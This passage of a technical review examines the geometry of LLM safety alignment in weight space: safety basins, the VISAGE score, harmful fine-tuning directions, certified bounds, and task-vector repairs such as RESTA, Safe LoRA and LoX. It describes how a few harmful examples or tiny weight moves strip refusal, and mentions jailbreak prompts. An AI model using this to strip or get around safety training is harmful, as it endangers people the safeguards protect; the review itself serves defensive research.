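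The small number of requests may also make the floor look smoother than it is. One changed reply out of 80 moves the score by 1.25 percentage points. If the 80 requests were a random sample from a larger set, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 percent. The first 80 requests also differ somewhat from the full list. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 90.0 percent of the first 80 requests but 85.2 percent of all 520.

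### A wide basin with a short way out

Random changes and fine-tuning explore very different parts of the space of weights. Peng and colleagues note that a fine-tuning run stays within a space of very few dimensions, and that a random direction is nearly at right angles to it. For two random directions in a space of n dimensions, they give the typical cosine of the angle between them as

√(2 / (πn))

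which is about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. Suppose, as a simplified case, that refusal fails once the weights have moved a distance c along one particular direction and that no other movement matters. A random move would typically have to be about 100,000 times as long as c before its component in that direction reached c. Gradient descent could go there directly, because the examples supply the slope.

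In a real model many directions affect refusal, and enough noise damages everything, so the true ratio is probably much smaller. But the simplified case shows why the two results are compatible. A random-direction plot measures the distance to the edge in a typical direction, while an attacker needs only one direction in which the edge is close. *AsFT* (2025), a paper on a defence for fine-tuning, accordingly calls the basin narrow. Similarly, in the backdoored image classifiers, a short move along a trained curve removed the backdoor, while random noise did not.

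The scales of the plots can hide this difference. A random-direction plot covers moves of up to half the length of the weights. An interpolation plot covers only the distance between two particular models, which may be very small after fine-tuning. So a basin that takes up half of an interpolation plot could be far narrower than one on a random-direction plot.

The basin is deep, wide in most directions and apparently narrow in a few. Its depth on these plots is the difference in attack success between the inside and the outside, which for Llama 2 is almost the whole scale. Attack success stays level around the centre and then rises steeply, so "shallow" would be a misleading description, even though ten examples are enough to leave the basin. This matters to developers because training a model to refuse even more reliably at its original weights would deepen the basin without necessarily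 moving its nearest edge.

### What VISAGE averages

Peng and colleagues proposed a single score for the basin, called VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation). For one random direction it is

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], with α drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5 and S(α) < S_max

where E means the average and S_max is 100 percent attack success. In words, one perturbs the model by many random amounts, subtracts attack success from 100 each time, and averages the results. The researchers then averaged over three random directions, having found that three came close to the result from eight. Llama 3 scored 90.40, Llama 2 scored 85.32, Mistral 82.04 and Vicuna 77.37.

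Taken literally, the condition S(α) < S_max excludes from the VISAGE score every perturbed model that complies with all the requests. A model that refuses every request up to α = 0.1 and none beyond would therefore score 100, and so would one that refuses every request up to α = 0.4 and none beyond, although its basin is four times as wide. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work. VISAGE is thus a poor guide to how far the weights can move, even in random directions.

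The paper nevertheless presents the score as a way to measure the risk of fine-tuning in advance. Its evidence is that Llama 2 had a higher score than Vicuna and lower attack success after the same harmful fine-tuning. (The paper lists Vicuna's score as 73.26 in this comparison and 77.37 elsewhere, but both are below Llama 2's.) With only two models, a score with no predictive value would rank them correctly half the time. The differences in attack success were also small, at 4.0 points after fine-tuning on 10 examples and 1.3 points after 100. Vicuna already complied with more harmful requests before fine-tuning, so measuring that would have given the same ranking without perturbing the weights.

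A later comparison gives the score less support. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured scores of 78.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 67.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 random directions and a newer Llama Guard as the scorer. After they fine-tuned both models on 3,000 randomly chosen examples of ordinary instructions, attack success rose to 12.7 percent for Qwen and 9.8 percent for Llama, so the model with the higher score ended up less safe. When they instead trained the models on four ordinary tasks in turn, Llama was less safe, with average attack success of 44.2 percent compared with 36.7 percent for Qwen. The two scores may not be comparable, because Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each model. None of this training used deliberately harmful data.

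The basin also depends on the system prompt, which is not part of the weights. When Peng and colleagues removed it, the VISAGE score fell from 85.32 to 80.68 for Llama 2, and from 74.11 to 20.78 for an older version of Mistral. Llama 2's system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, raised the older Mistral's score to 85.66 but lowered the newer one's from 82.04 to 73.69, although Peng and colleagues say it makes every model safer. Anyone who downloads a model also chooses its system prompt, so a developer who relies on the basin should measure it with the least protective prompt.

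For some inputs, slightly changing the original weights can make a model safer. With no system prompt, certain small random changes made Vicuna refuse more often. Perturbing the weights also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Of six jailbreaks known to work on Llama 2, four succeeded on the original weights, but some slightly perturbed models resisted them much better. These prompts probably exploited details of one exact set of weights. The researchers point out that an attacker could respond by searching for prompts that work on several perturbed copies at once.

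### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

All four models in the original study date from 2024 or earlier, but later work has found basins around newer ones. Bach and colleagues plotted a wide basin around Qwen2.5 7B, and *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the mapping to benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. *HarmRLVR* (2025) found a basin around a safety-tuned model and high attack success almost everywhere around a harmfully trained version of it.

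*Panacea* (2025) reports that random noise returned a harmfully fine-tuned model to a safe state, which seems to conflict with such a plateau. However, accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell significantly as the noise grew, so the noise may have reduced harmful answers partly by damaging the model. The result could also depend on the scorer, because a harmful-content classifier would rate a garbled reply as safe, while a search for refusal phrases would count it as a successful attack.

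*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that even small random changes to a safety-tuned model's weights may be enough to weaken refusal, whether they come from added noise or from quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. This is compatible with a basin, since the effect depends on the size of the change and on the model, but it counts against treating the flat region as a guarantee that refusal will survive.

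The nearest work that maps loss instead of attack success is *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, by Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025). They measured loss on a 20-by-20 grid around Llama 3 8B Instruct, before and after ordinary fine-tuning, along directions derived from gradients on harmful and benign inputs. Between the two maps, the loss's curvature pattern differed by only 1.46 percent on harmful content, compared with 20.37 percent on general text. The harmful content came from a list of instructions, so this loss may not be the compliance loss that harmful fine-tuning lowers. The grid also extended only 0.01 in each direction from each model, and neither model had been harmfully fine-tuned.

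## Qwen2.5: random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions compared

Random changes to a model's weights reveal little about harmful fine-tuning unless someone compares the two on the same scale. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8B Mistral model in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. They revised the paper and published it in 2026 as *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They scored each altered model on refusal, mathematics, coding and general ability.

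They describe nested basins. Pretraining creates a wide basin of basic capability, and later fine-tuning creates basins inside it for particular abilities, including safety. On this account, the weights can leave the safety basin while they are still in the larger one. Refusal then fails in a model that otherwise works, with no ridge of capability loss at the point of failure. Peng and colleagues saw something similar along one random direction in Llama 2. Tamper resistance, though, depends on whether the same holds in the direction that harmful fine-tuning takes.

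### Three directions of equal length

Each curve in the comparison has the form

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

where θ is the original set of weights, S is a score on some test, d is a direction and α sets how far the weights move.

For a random direction, each entry of d is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The length of such a vector is almost exactly √n for a model with n weights, or about 87,000 for Qwen2.5 7B, which has about 7.6 billion weights. At α = 0.01, each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the full weight vector moves a distance of about 870.

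The worst-case direction is the one that does the most damage for a given length. If g is the gradient of the loss, a small move changes the loss by about αgᵀd, which is largest when d points the same way as g. Scaled to the common length, that gives

d = √n · g / ‖g‖

For larger moves, the gradient changes along the way, so one has to search for the worst direction and may not find it. A worst-case curve therefore, if anything, overstates the model's robustness.

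A fine-tuning direction comes from training the model and subtracting. If A is the original model and B the fine-tuned one, then

d = √n · (B − A) / ‖B − A‖

In random directions, scores stayed nearly the same over a wide range and then collapsed. The 2026 version calls the landscape in worst-case directions "consistently sharp and detrimental". When the direction came from ten steps of harmful fine-tuning, refusal collapsed while the scores for mathematics, coding and general ability were largely maintained.

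Chen and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in a nearly worst-case direction and so rapidly degrades the model's capabilities. This is consistent with the last result because they count safety as a capability. The direction is close to the worst one for refusal but plainly not for mathematics. This is the combination an attacker wants, and it fits the proposal in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) that refusal depends on a small set of sensitive directions.

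### How far away the fine-tuned model is

Putting all the directions on one scale makes the curves comparable, but it also makes it easy to overlook how close B is to A. Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on AdvBench, the list of harmful requests that Peng and colleagues also used, moved the weights a total of only 0.071 units. One step on their grid of α values moves the weights about 44 units. B therefore lies at an α of roughly 0.0000008, and the first grid point after A is about 600 times as far from A as B is.

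On the linear interpolation scale, where λ = 0 is A and λ = 1 is B, the grid's first step goes from λ = 0 to about λ = 600. The curve therefore extrapolates far beyond B and includes no measurements between A and B.

It is still useful evidence about a capability barrier. Ability was intact at A and at a point on the same line hundreds of times further from A than B is, which is hard to reconcile with a broad ridge of capability loss. There could still be a narrow ridge very close to A, where the loss rises and falls again within a tiny fraction of the first grid step.

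The earlier bound on a hidden rise, Mh²/8, shows how sharp such a ridge would have to be. For capability loss to rise by 0.1 between A and B, with h = 0.071, there must be a point where

M ≥ 8 × 0.1 / 0.071² ≈ 160

A researcher can measure directly whether a language model's loss curves this sharply in this direction, without building any blends, but would need to measure at several points on the line. Measuring curvature in random directions would not reveal this, because the worst-case curves show that a few directions are much sharper than the rest.

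The evidence is also limited because the scores for mathematics, coding and general ability measure accuracy, which can hold steady while the loss rises. Measuring a capability barrier requires the capability loss of A, B and the blends between them, but Chen and colleagues' comparison gives the accuracy of models far past B.

The grid is also too coarse to locate the point at which refusal fails. Refusal could drop gradually from A to B or all at once near one end, and either would look like a sharp drop at the first step.

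### What 99 percent confidence covers

Random directions are easy to sample, so Chen and colleagues could estimate how many leave safety intact. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, they are 99 percent confident that more than 90 percent do.

If at most 90 percent of directions were safe, the chance that k randomly chosen directions were all safe would be at most 0.9ᵏ. For k = 44 this is just under 1 percent, so 44 safe directions in a row would be enough to claim with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of directions are safe. If one direction failed, the same claim would take 64 tests in total. The number of weights doesn't enter into the calculation, so a few dozen tests can support a claim about a space with billions of dimensions.

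But the claim is about typical directions, and an attacker doesn't use one. In the AdvBench run, fine-tuning moved the weights 0.071 units from A to B. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each weight moves them about 870 units in total, about 12,000 times as far, yet its component in any one fixed direction also has a standard deviation of 0.01. The fine-tune's movement is therefore seven standard deviations, and fewer than one random draw in a trillion would move the weights that far towards B.

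This adds a measured distance to the earlier argument about narrow exits from the Llama 2 basin.

*AsFT* defines an alignment direction as the difference in weights between a safety-tuned model and an unaligned one, and reports that changes orthogonal (at right angles) to that direction rapidly compromise safety. This appears to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that most random directions are harmless over a long distance, since a random direction is also nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction. The findings can both be right, because the orthogonal directions make up almost the entire space, and safety may barely change along most of them but fall steeply along some. Together, the results imply that the danger of a change depends on its length and on which of the billions of orthogonal directions it takes, not merely on whether it is orthogonal.

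### Basins in scores but not in likelihoods

Chen and colleagues found the basins when they used pass-or-fail scores but not when they used likelihoods, the probabilities the model gives to particular text. This matters for loss barriers because loss is computed from likelihoods, so it can change even where a score stays flat.

In the earlier example of two competing replies, the score jumped only where one reply overtook the other. Longer answers make such a jump sharper. If a solution to a mathematics problem has 200 tokens and a single wrong token makes the solution wrong, a model with a 0.1 percent chance of error on each token solves the problem 82 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance of error on each token, the model solves it 13 percent of the time.

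Chen and colleagues respond that thresholding, the conversion of a gradual quantity into pass or fail, is not the whole cause of the basins. They are probably right in one respect, because they also report that larger models withstand more random noise, and a threshold alone wouldn't produce that pattern. In the example of the two replies, the width of the flat stretch depends on how far one reply is ahead at the start and how fast the noise reduces its lead, which are both properties of the model. The threshold flattens the basin's floor and sharpens its edge, but something about the larger models must make their basins wider.

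If the likelihoods of refusals and harmful answers behave like those Chen and colleagues studied, the finding also supports the earlier suspicion about Llama 2 that harmful fine-tuning has a slope to follow even in the middle of the safety basin.

The same finding slightly weakens the evidence against a capability barrier. Since mathematics and coding scores hold up far beyond B, they could stay high despite some increase in capability loss. A severe barrier would still have lowered them, because a model that can no longer produce sensible text can't pass a coding test.

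### A guarantee that covers every direction

Sampling can't rule out a rare bad direction, but a mathematical bound can say something about all of them at once. Chen and colleagues argue that the size of the basin in random directions limits how much damage any fine-tuning can do, harmful fine-tuning included. The bound applies to a smoothed score, meaning the average score of many noisy copies of the model:

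Ŝ(θ) = E[S(θ + ε)]

Here E is the average, S lies between 0 and 1, and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in every weight.

Suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ. The noisy copies used to form a cloud around θ, and now they form a cloud of the same shape around θ + Δ. The two clouds overlap, so the averages cannot differ without limit. To find the largest possible drop, imagine an opponent who may choose the score function S freely, provided that the average around θ stays at its measured value. At a point that lies x away from θ, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

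exp[(xᵀΔ − ½‖Δ‖²) / σ²]

This ratio depends on x only through xᵀΔ, which measures how far x lies in the direction of the move. The opponent's best strategy is to put all the good scores where the ratio is lowest, on the side facing away from Δ, and give every point on the other side a score of zero. The worst landscape is therefore a plateau that ends in a single straight cliff across the attacker's path.

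What remains is a calculation in one dimension. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the old cloud to have the average Ŝ(θ), the cliff must be at a distance σΦ⁻¹(Ŝ(θ)) from θ in the direction of Δ. The new cloud is closer to the cliff by ‖Δ‖, and so

Ŝ(θ + Δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(θ)) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

The right-hand side is above 0.5 only if ‖Δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(Ŝ(θ)). With noise of σ = 0.003 and a smoothed score of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the guarantee covers deliberate changes to the weights with a total length of less than about 0.0038. The random noise that the model tolerates is far longer, at 0.003 × √(7.6 billion), or about 260.

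The harmful fine-tune moved the weights by 0.071. The table repeats the calculation at three noise levels, with a smoothed score of 0.9 each time. The paper uses the first level in its main discussion of the bound and the second in its statistical claim about safety. The third appears in an appendix, where the main text has 0.003 instead.

| Noise per weight | Length of the noise | Guaranteed radius | Harmful fine-tune as a multiple of the radius |
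|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 260 | 0.0038 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 870 | 0.013 | 5.5 |
| 0.03 | 2,600 | 0.038 | 1.8 |

The second row combines the two results. If at least 90 percent of noisy copies stay safe at a noise level of 0.01, then most noisy copies would still be safe after any move of less than 0.013, in any direction. Guarantees against an unrestricted attacker are rare in this field, but this one doesn't cover a ten-step fine-tune, which moves the weights farther than that.

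The fine-tuning distance of 0.071 is also small. In its first step, Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a common order of magnitude, changing all 7.6 billion weights by that amount moves the model a distance of about 0.87. Distances therefore vary greatly with the training settings, and other harmful fine-tunes may move the weights much further than the one Chen and colleagues measured.

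A better proof alone wouldn't extend the radius, because the plateau with the straight cliff meets the bound exactly. A larger guarantee would need some further fact about real models that rules out such a landscape. More testing wouldn't help much either. To cover a move of 0.071 at a noise level of 0.003, the smoothed score would have to be within one part in 10¹²³ of 1, which no feasible number of samples could establish. The guarantee would also cover that move if a model still scored 0.9 at a noise level of about 0.055.

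Even inside the radius, the bound covers only the average over noisy copies of the fine-tuned model. An attacker runs the fine-tuned model without adding noise. That model could comply with every request while most of its noisy copies refused, and the inequality would still hold. A similar effect may explain why random noise restored safe behaviour in a harmfully fine-tuned model, as *Panacea* reports. A developer who serves a model through an interface could add noise to the weights before the model answers, but once the weights are public, whoever downloads them decides whether to add it.

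The bound of 0.0038, at the lowest noise level, is only a lower limit on the distance at which refusal fails, and the true distance could be much larger. If the AdvBench run did remove refusal, the true distance must be less than 0.071 in at least one direction, but that is almost twenty times the bound.

### Widening the basin

If the guaranteed radius grows with the noise a model can tolerate, a developer might train the model to tolerate more noise. Chen and colleagues propose an optimizer (a rule for updating the weights) that does this by adding random noise to the weights during training, so that the model learns to do well across a range of nearby weights. They suggest this could make basins about five times as wide.

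A fivefold increase would raise the noise a safety basin withstands from 0.01 to 0.05 and the guaranteed radius from 0.013 to 0.064, slightly less than the harmful fine-tune's 0.071. The attacker could respond by training for longer, but the effort an attack requires would at least begin to depend on something the developer controls.

Chen and colleagues tried the optimizer on a language model much smaller than the chat models in the rest of the paper. It is an open question whether the wider basin would also appear in a model with billions of weights, and whether it would then survive safety training.

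The other reason concerns which directions the method flattens. For small σ, the average loss over the noise is approximately

E[L(θ + ε)] ≈ L(θ) + ½σ² tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures in n perpendicular directions. Training with noise pushes that sum down. Suppose one direction is a million times as sharply curved as the average. In a model with 7.6 billion weights it still contributes only about 0.013 percent of the total, so the training has little reason to flatten it in particular. An optimizer of this kind could widen the basin in nearly every direction and leave the attacker's exit about where it was. The bound says how far away that exit must be at a minimum, and for any realistic noise level the minimum is small.

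A more informative test would be to take two models, one trained with the optimizer and one without, fine-tune both on the same harmful examples, and compare how many steps each takes to stop refusing.

### Measurements between refusing and complying models

No published work appears to measure capability, refusal or compliance loss at a series of points on a line or curve between a safety-tuned model and its harmfully fine-tuned version. Several papers come close in different ways.

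Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, interpolated between models that differ in safety training. They worked mostly with a small transformer and an artificial language whose instructions each combine an operation with the text to perform it on. Some combinations count as unsafe, much as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" is not. The researchers first trained a model to follow all instructions, then trained it to answer unsafe ones with a null token, which stands in for a refusal. They did this second step in three ways: training on the preferred answers alone, direct preference optimization, which compares preferred and rejected answers, and unlearning, which in this case also trains the model away from the rejected answers.

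They then built models of the form

W(α) = W_IT + αΔW

where W_IT is the instruction-following model and ΔW is the change made by safety training. At α = 0 the model complies with unsafe instructions and at α = 1 it refuses them, so this is a line between a complying model and a refusing one. They tested α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and at several values beyond.

The plots show how accurately each model follows safe, unsafe and jailbreak instructions, rather than loss, and they include only three points between the two models. The refusing model was trained from the complying one, whereas a harmfully fine-tuned model is trained from a model that already refuses. Losing that refusal behavior need not return its weights to where they were before it learned to refuse.

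Jain and colleagues also interpolated between pairs of models that had received different kinds of safety training. Jailbreaks succeeded less and less often along the path from the model trained on preferred answers to the unlearning model, while accuracy on ordinary instructions held steady. They conclude that all the safety-tuned models are linearly connected and lie in the same loss basin. The accuracy results only partly support this, for the same reasons that applied to Chen and colleagues' scores. The result makes it less likely that safety training scatters models into separate regions, but it doesn't settle whether harmful training moves models into a separate region, because all the models they connected were safety-trained.

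For a real model, Llama 2 7B, they interpolated from the pretrained version to the chat version in steps of 0.1 and measured how far apart safe and unsafe requests are in the model's internal activations. The separation grew towards the chat model. This is a finer grid on a relevant line, but the separation is neither a loss nor a refusal rate.

*Booster* (2024), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, measures the relevant losses along a different route. It starts from a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B and tracks the loss on harmful examples during training. Fine-tuning on harmful data reduced this loss significantly, but fine-tuning on SST2, a dataset for judging whether film reviews are positive, did not. The paper also tracks the loss on harmful examples held out from training, which is closer to the model's general compliance loss.

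This is the descent along the training path expected from the earlier argument. *Booster*'s proposed defence follows from the same plot. It trains the model in advance so that the loss on harmful data falls more slowly when someone later fine-tunes on it, which makes the slope gentler without creating a loss barrier.

The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) also reports the loss on safety-training data, which corresponds to refusal loss, for models fine-tuned on data with different proportions of harmful examples. In a model that never had safety training, this loss started high and stayed high however much harmful data the fine-tuning included. Each value is for a finished model, so together they show how the endpoint changes with the data but not the loss at the weights in between.

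The missing experiment would take little compute, because the blends need no training. A researcher who has both A and B could build 25 blends and measure each one's loss on ordinary text, refusals and held-out harmful answers. They could measure the same losses along the path that training took, using copies of the model saved during fine-tuning. The researcher would need to store the weights at high numerical precision because the move is only 0.071 long. Rounding could otherwise erase most of the difference between neighbouring blends and produce a flat loss curve that doesn't reflect the actual landscape.

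## Task arithmetic: adding and subtracting safety as a weight difference

No loss curve is available for the line between a safety-tuned model and its harmfully fine-tuned copy, but many researchers have built models on or near that line. They add or subtract the difference between two sets of weights to change a model's behaviour without training it. Their papers report refusal rates and test scores, which are only indirect evidence of whether a loss barrier separates the two models.

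Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method. They fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted its old weights from its new ones:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

They called this difference a task vector. One can add it to any model θ with the same architecture, scaled by a factor λ:

θ_new = θ + λτ

If θ is the model before fine-tuning, this becomes

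θ_new = (1 − λ)θ_before + λθ_after

which is linear interpolation. Subtracting the vector means choosing a negative λ. The new model then lies on the same straight line, but on the far side of the starting model. A λ above 1 goes past the fine-tuned model instead. Both are extrapolation. If θ is some third model, the new weights lie on a parallel line, which may pass through neither of the two models that define the vector.

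### Subtracting toxicity

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tuned it to be more toxic, using online comments with high toxicity ratings. They then computed the task vector and subtracted a multiple of it from the original model's weights. They measured the resulting model's toxicity in a thousand generated texts and its perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
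|---|---|---|
| Vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |

These three models lie on one straight line in the order of the table, with the original model between a less toxic model and a much more toxic one. Converted from perplexity to loss per token, their values are 2.83, 2.80 and 2.81, so the original model has the lowest loss. A broad capability barrier centred on the original model would have raised the middle value, although three points could easily miss a narrow one. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ using held-out data, so the result shows that a good value exists, but not that every value works.

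The effect depended on the vector's direction, since a random vector of the same size left both toxicity and perplexity unchanged. Training the model to raise its loss on toxic comments eliminated toxic texts but raised perplexity above ten billion. In a large image model, subtracting task vectors lowered average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. Random vectors lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much, but reduced average accuracy on the target tasks only to 60.9 percent.

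Ilharco and colleagues also saved checkpoints of image models during fine-tuning and found that the task vector soon pointed in nearly its final direction. A training path like this stays fairly close to the straight line between its ends, so the loss on the line should resemble the loss along the path, which training has lowered. This gives some reason to think the earlier argument about descent also applies to the straight line, at least for short fine-tunes with a small learning rate. As the learning rate increased, models made by adding task vectors lost accuracy faster than the individual fine-tuned models did.

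In a later test on a larger model, Llama 2 7B, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that ordinary task vectors did not reduce toxicity effectively. The toxic vector shared a component with vectors for unrelated tasks, so subtracting the toxic vector also harmed reasoning and general knowledge. The paper used seven other fine-tuned models to estimate the shared component and removed it from the toxic vector before subtracting. This reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on the other tasks.

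### What a successful edit implies

An edited model that still works has low capability loss, so if the models at several values of λ all work, no broad capability barrier lies across that stretch of the line. Combining task vectors can also provide evidence about points off the line. Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors for all eight image tasks to one model, which reached 91.2 percent of the accuracy of eight separate specialist models. However, all their models came from the same pretrained weights, so these results provide little evidence about unrelated models.

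When the weights move a small distance along τ, the change in each score depends on how that score's gradient lines up with τ. Refusal can therefore rise whether or not the same move also changes arithmetic performance, writing style and answer length. So a successful edit does not imply that safety is a separate component that can be removed or restored, which would require part of the weight difference to control refusal and nothing else.

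Blending a model's weights with those of a model that refuses is guaranteed to restore refusal at some point, because blends close enough to the refusing model also refuse. The informative result is how much of the first model's ability remains when refusal returns.

### Restoring refusal by merging and adding

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned safety-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on reasoning, medical dialogue, coding or using software tools. They then interpolated between each fine-tuned model and the safety-tuned model it came from, and averaged the results over three training runs.

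Fine-tuning raised attack success in every case. Merging often brought it back close to its original level while keeping or improving performance on the new task. As λ changed, the trade-off between task performance and attack success formed a smooth curve. Merging also restored much of the instruction-following ability that Llama 3 had lost. Some merged models therefore kept the new skill and regained most of their refusals, which would be hard to achieve across a large capability barrier. Farn and colleagues used only benign training data, so they interpolated between a safety-tuned model A and an ordinary fine-tune, not a harmful one.

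A harmful fine-tune does supply the vector in RESTA, a method from Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*. They wanted a vector for safety alone. Subtracting a pretrained model from its chat version would also capture everything the chat model had learned about being helpful. They therefore fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers to obtain a harmful copy B, and used A − B as the safety vector. They then fine-tuned the chat model on five ordinary tasks: following instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, coding, and mathematics. To each resulting model C they added half the safety vector:

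θ_new = C + 0.5(A − B)

The table shows the average share of harmful answers (%) on two sets of questions. LoRA fine-tunes a model by learning a small low-rank addition to the weights instead of changing them all.

| Questions and type of fine-tuning | Original chat model | After fine-tuning | With safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA, LoRA | 2.18 | 33.57 | 13.22 |
| CatQA, all weights | 2.18 | 22.16 | 4.68 |
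| HarmfulQA, LoRA | 1.53 | 18.21 | 5.85 |
| HarmfulQA, all weights | 1.53 | 10.60 | 1.54 |

The 100 harmful training questions came from CatQA, so HarmfulQA is the fairer test. Task performance fell by an average of 2.41 percent of the fine-tuned score with LoRA and 0.47 percent with full fine-tuning. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied how much of the safety vector they added to the Chinese model, task performance stayed near its original level up to the full vector, and by that point safety had returned to the chat model's level.

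RESTA uses A − B, the difference this report asks about, but it never samples models between A and B, so a loss barrier there would not affect it. If C were equal to A, the formula would give A + 0.5(A − B), which is λ = −0.5 on the line through A and B. RESTA's models therefore lie on the side of A away from the harmful model, shifted by whatever the ordinary fine-tuning changed. Its success suggests that capability holds up on that side, and that the direction from B to A also increases refusal in neighbouring models.

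Contrastive weight steering builds its vector from two small fine-tunes of one model, one that trains a behaviour and one that trains its opposite. For refusal, these could be a run on refusals and a run on compliance. If θ₀ is the starting model and θ₊ and θ₋ are the two results, subtracting one change from the other gives

(θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

The starting model cancels out, and so do any changes common to both runs, such as adapting to the format of the training data. RESTA's vector retains those changes because only one of its two models had the extra training. Subtraction still can't separate refusal from other differences between the two training sets, such as answer length.

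### What Safe LoRA keeps of a harmful fine-tune

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a weight difference to filter LoRA fine-tuning updates. For each layer, it computes V, the chat model's weights minus the pretrained model's. It then compares the layer's LoRA update, ΔW, with the projection of ΔW onto V, and replaces ΔW with the projection if the two differ too much.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised attack success from 3.03 to 95.76 percent, and projecting every layer brought it back to 3.03 percent. A score for general conversation fell from 6.31 to 4.54 after the fine-tuning and recovered to 6.34 after the projection. These figures are consistent with a complete repair, but also with the projection having erased nearly all of the fine-tuning and returned the model to A.

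The formula makes that explanation plausible. In the version that Hsu and colleagues mainly used, the filter multiplies ΔW by

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the length of V when one treats its entries as a single list of numbers. Unlike a true projection, C depends on the size of V, and doubling V doubles C. If σ is the most that V can stretch a vector of length one, then C can stretch a vector by at most σ²/‖V‖, which is never more than σ. When σ is below 1, the filter shrinks every possible update, in whatever direction it points.

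Hsu and colleagues also tried the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, on the attention matrices they edited in Llama 2 7B. These matrices are square, so either VᵀV has no inverse and the formula fails, or the projection equals the identity matrix and leaves the harmful update unchanged. Yet they report that the exact projection reduced a harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.18 on a scale of 1 to 5. A projection onto a safety direction could not explain this reduction, though rounding error or a modified inverse could.

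A mixed dataset provides better evidence of a selective effect. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, then filtered only seven layers. Attack success fell from 45.45 to 8.79 percent, while the summarisation score, which was 34 before fine-tuning, fell only from 50.66 to 49.79. So a few layers accounted for much of the lost refusal and little of the new skill. Resetting those seven layers to their original weights would test whether V is useful for anything beyond identifying them.

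Safe LoRA, RESTA and merging are all applied after fine-tuning. They help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, or a user who wants to keep the refusals. Someone who deliberately removes refusal from an open-weight model would not apply them.

### Going past the safety-tuned model

A developer could instead edit the weights before release. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, did this by exaggerating the change that safety training had made. They began with the pretrained Llama 2 7B and trained it on 65,600 pairs of better and worse answers. For each layer, they split the resulting change ΔW into simple pieces ordered by size, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. Adding only the six largest pieces to the pretrained model was enough to bring attack success down to the fully trained model's level. LoX (low-rank extrapolation) adds those pieces a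 second time:

W_LoX = W_pretrained + ΔW + αP(ΔW)

Here P keeps the six largest pieces, and α was 1.25 in the main experiments. Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model with and without this edit. The table gives attack success (%) on 100 harmful requests after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 63 | 9 |
| 10 examples of total obedience | 84.3 | 42.3 |
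| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 52 | 7 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 32 | 9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11 | 0 |

The results for the obedience examples are averages of three runs, and with LoX the attack success rates in those runs were 12, 38 and 77 percent. Smaller edits made this attack more effective, with average success of 97.6 percent at α = 0.5. In a model with less safety training, LoX at full strength also raised attack success, from 69.3 to 81.3 percent. Moving the weights away from the pretrained model therefore does not steadily increase their distance to the nearest point where the model becomes unsafe.

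Longer training also weakened the protection. With a higher learning rate and more passes through Dolly, the most helpful LoX model had an attack success rate of 33 percent, compared with 60 percent for the most helpful model without LoX. LoX seems to increase the amount of fine-tuning needed to make the model comply with harmful requests, but not to prevent it. This would be expected if safety declined gradually over a longer distance in weight space, or dropped sharply at a point farther away.

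Perin and colleagues mapped attack success around the model and concluded that it had been in a "narrow valley" near the unsafe region, and that LoX moved it to a flatter region. Their map has two axes, the direction of the extrapolation and an average direction of ordinary fine-tuning. It therefore shows flatness for training on Alpaca or GSM8K, but an attacker's training could move the weights in a direction the map doesn't cover.

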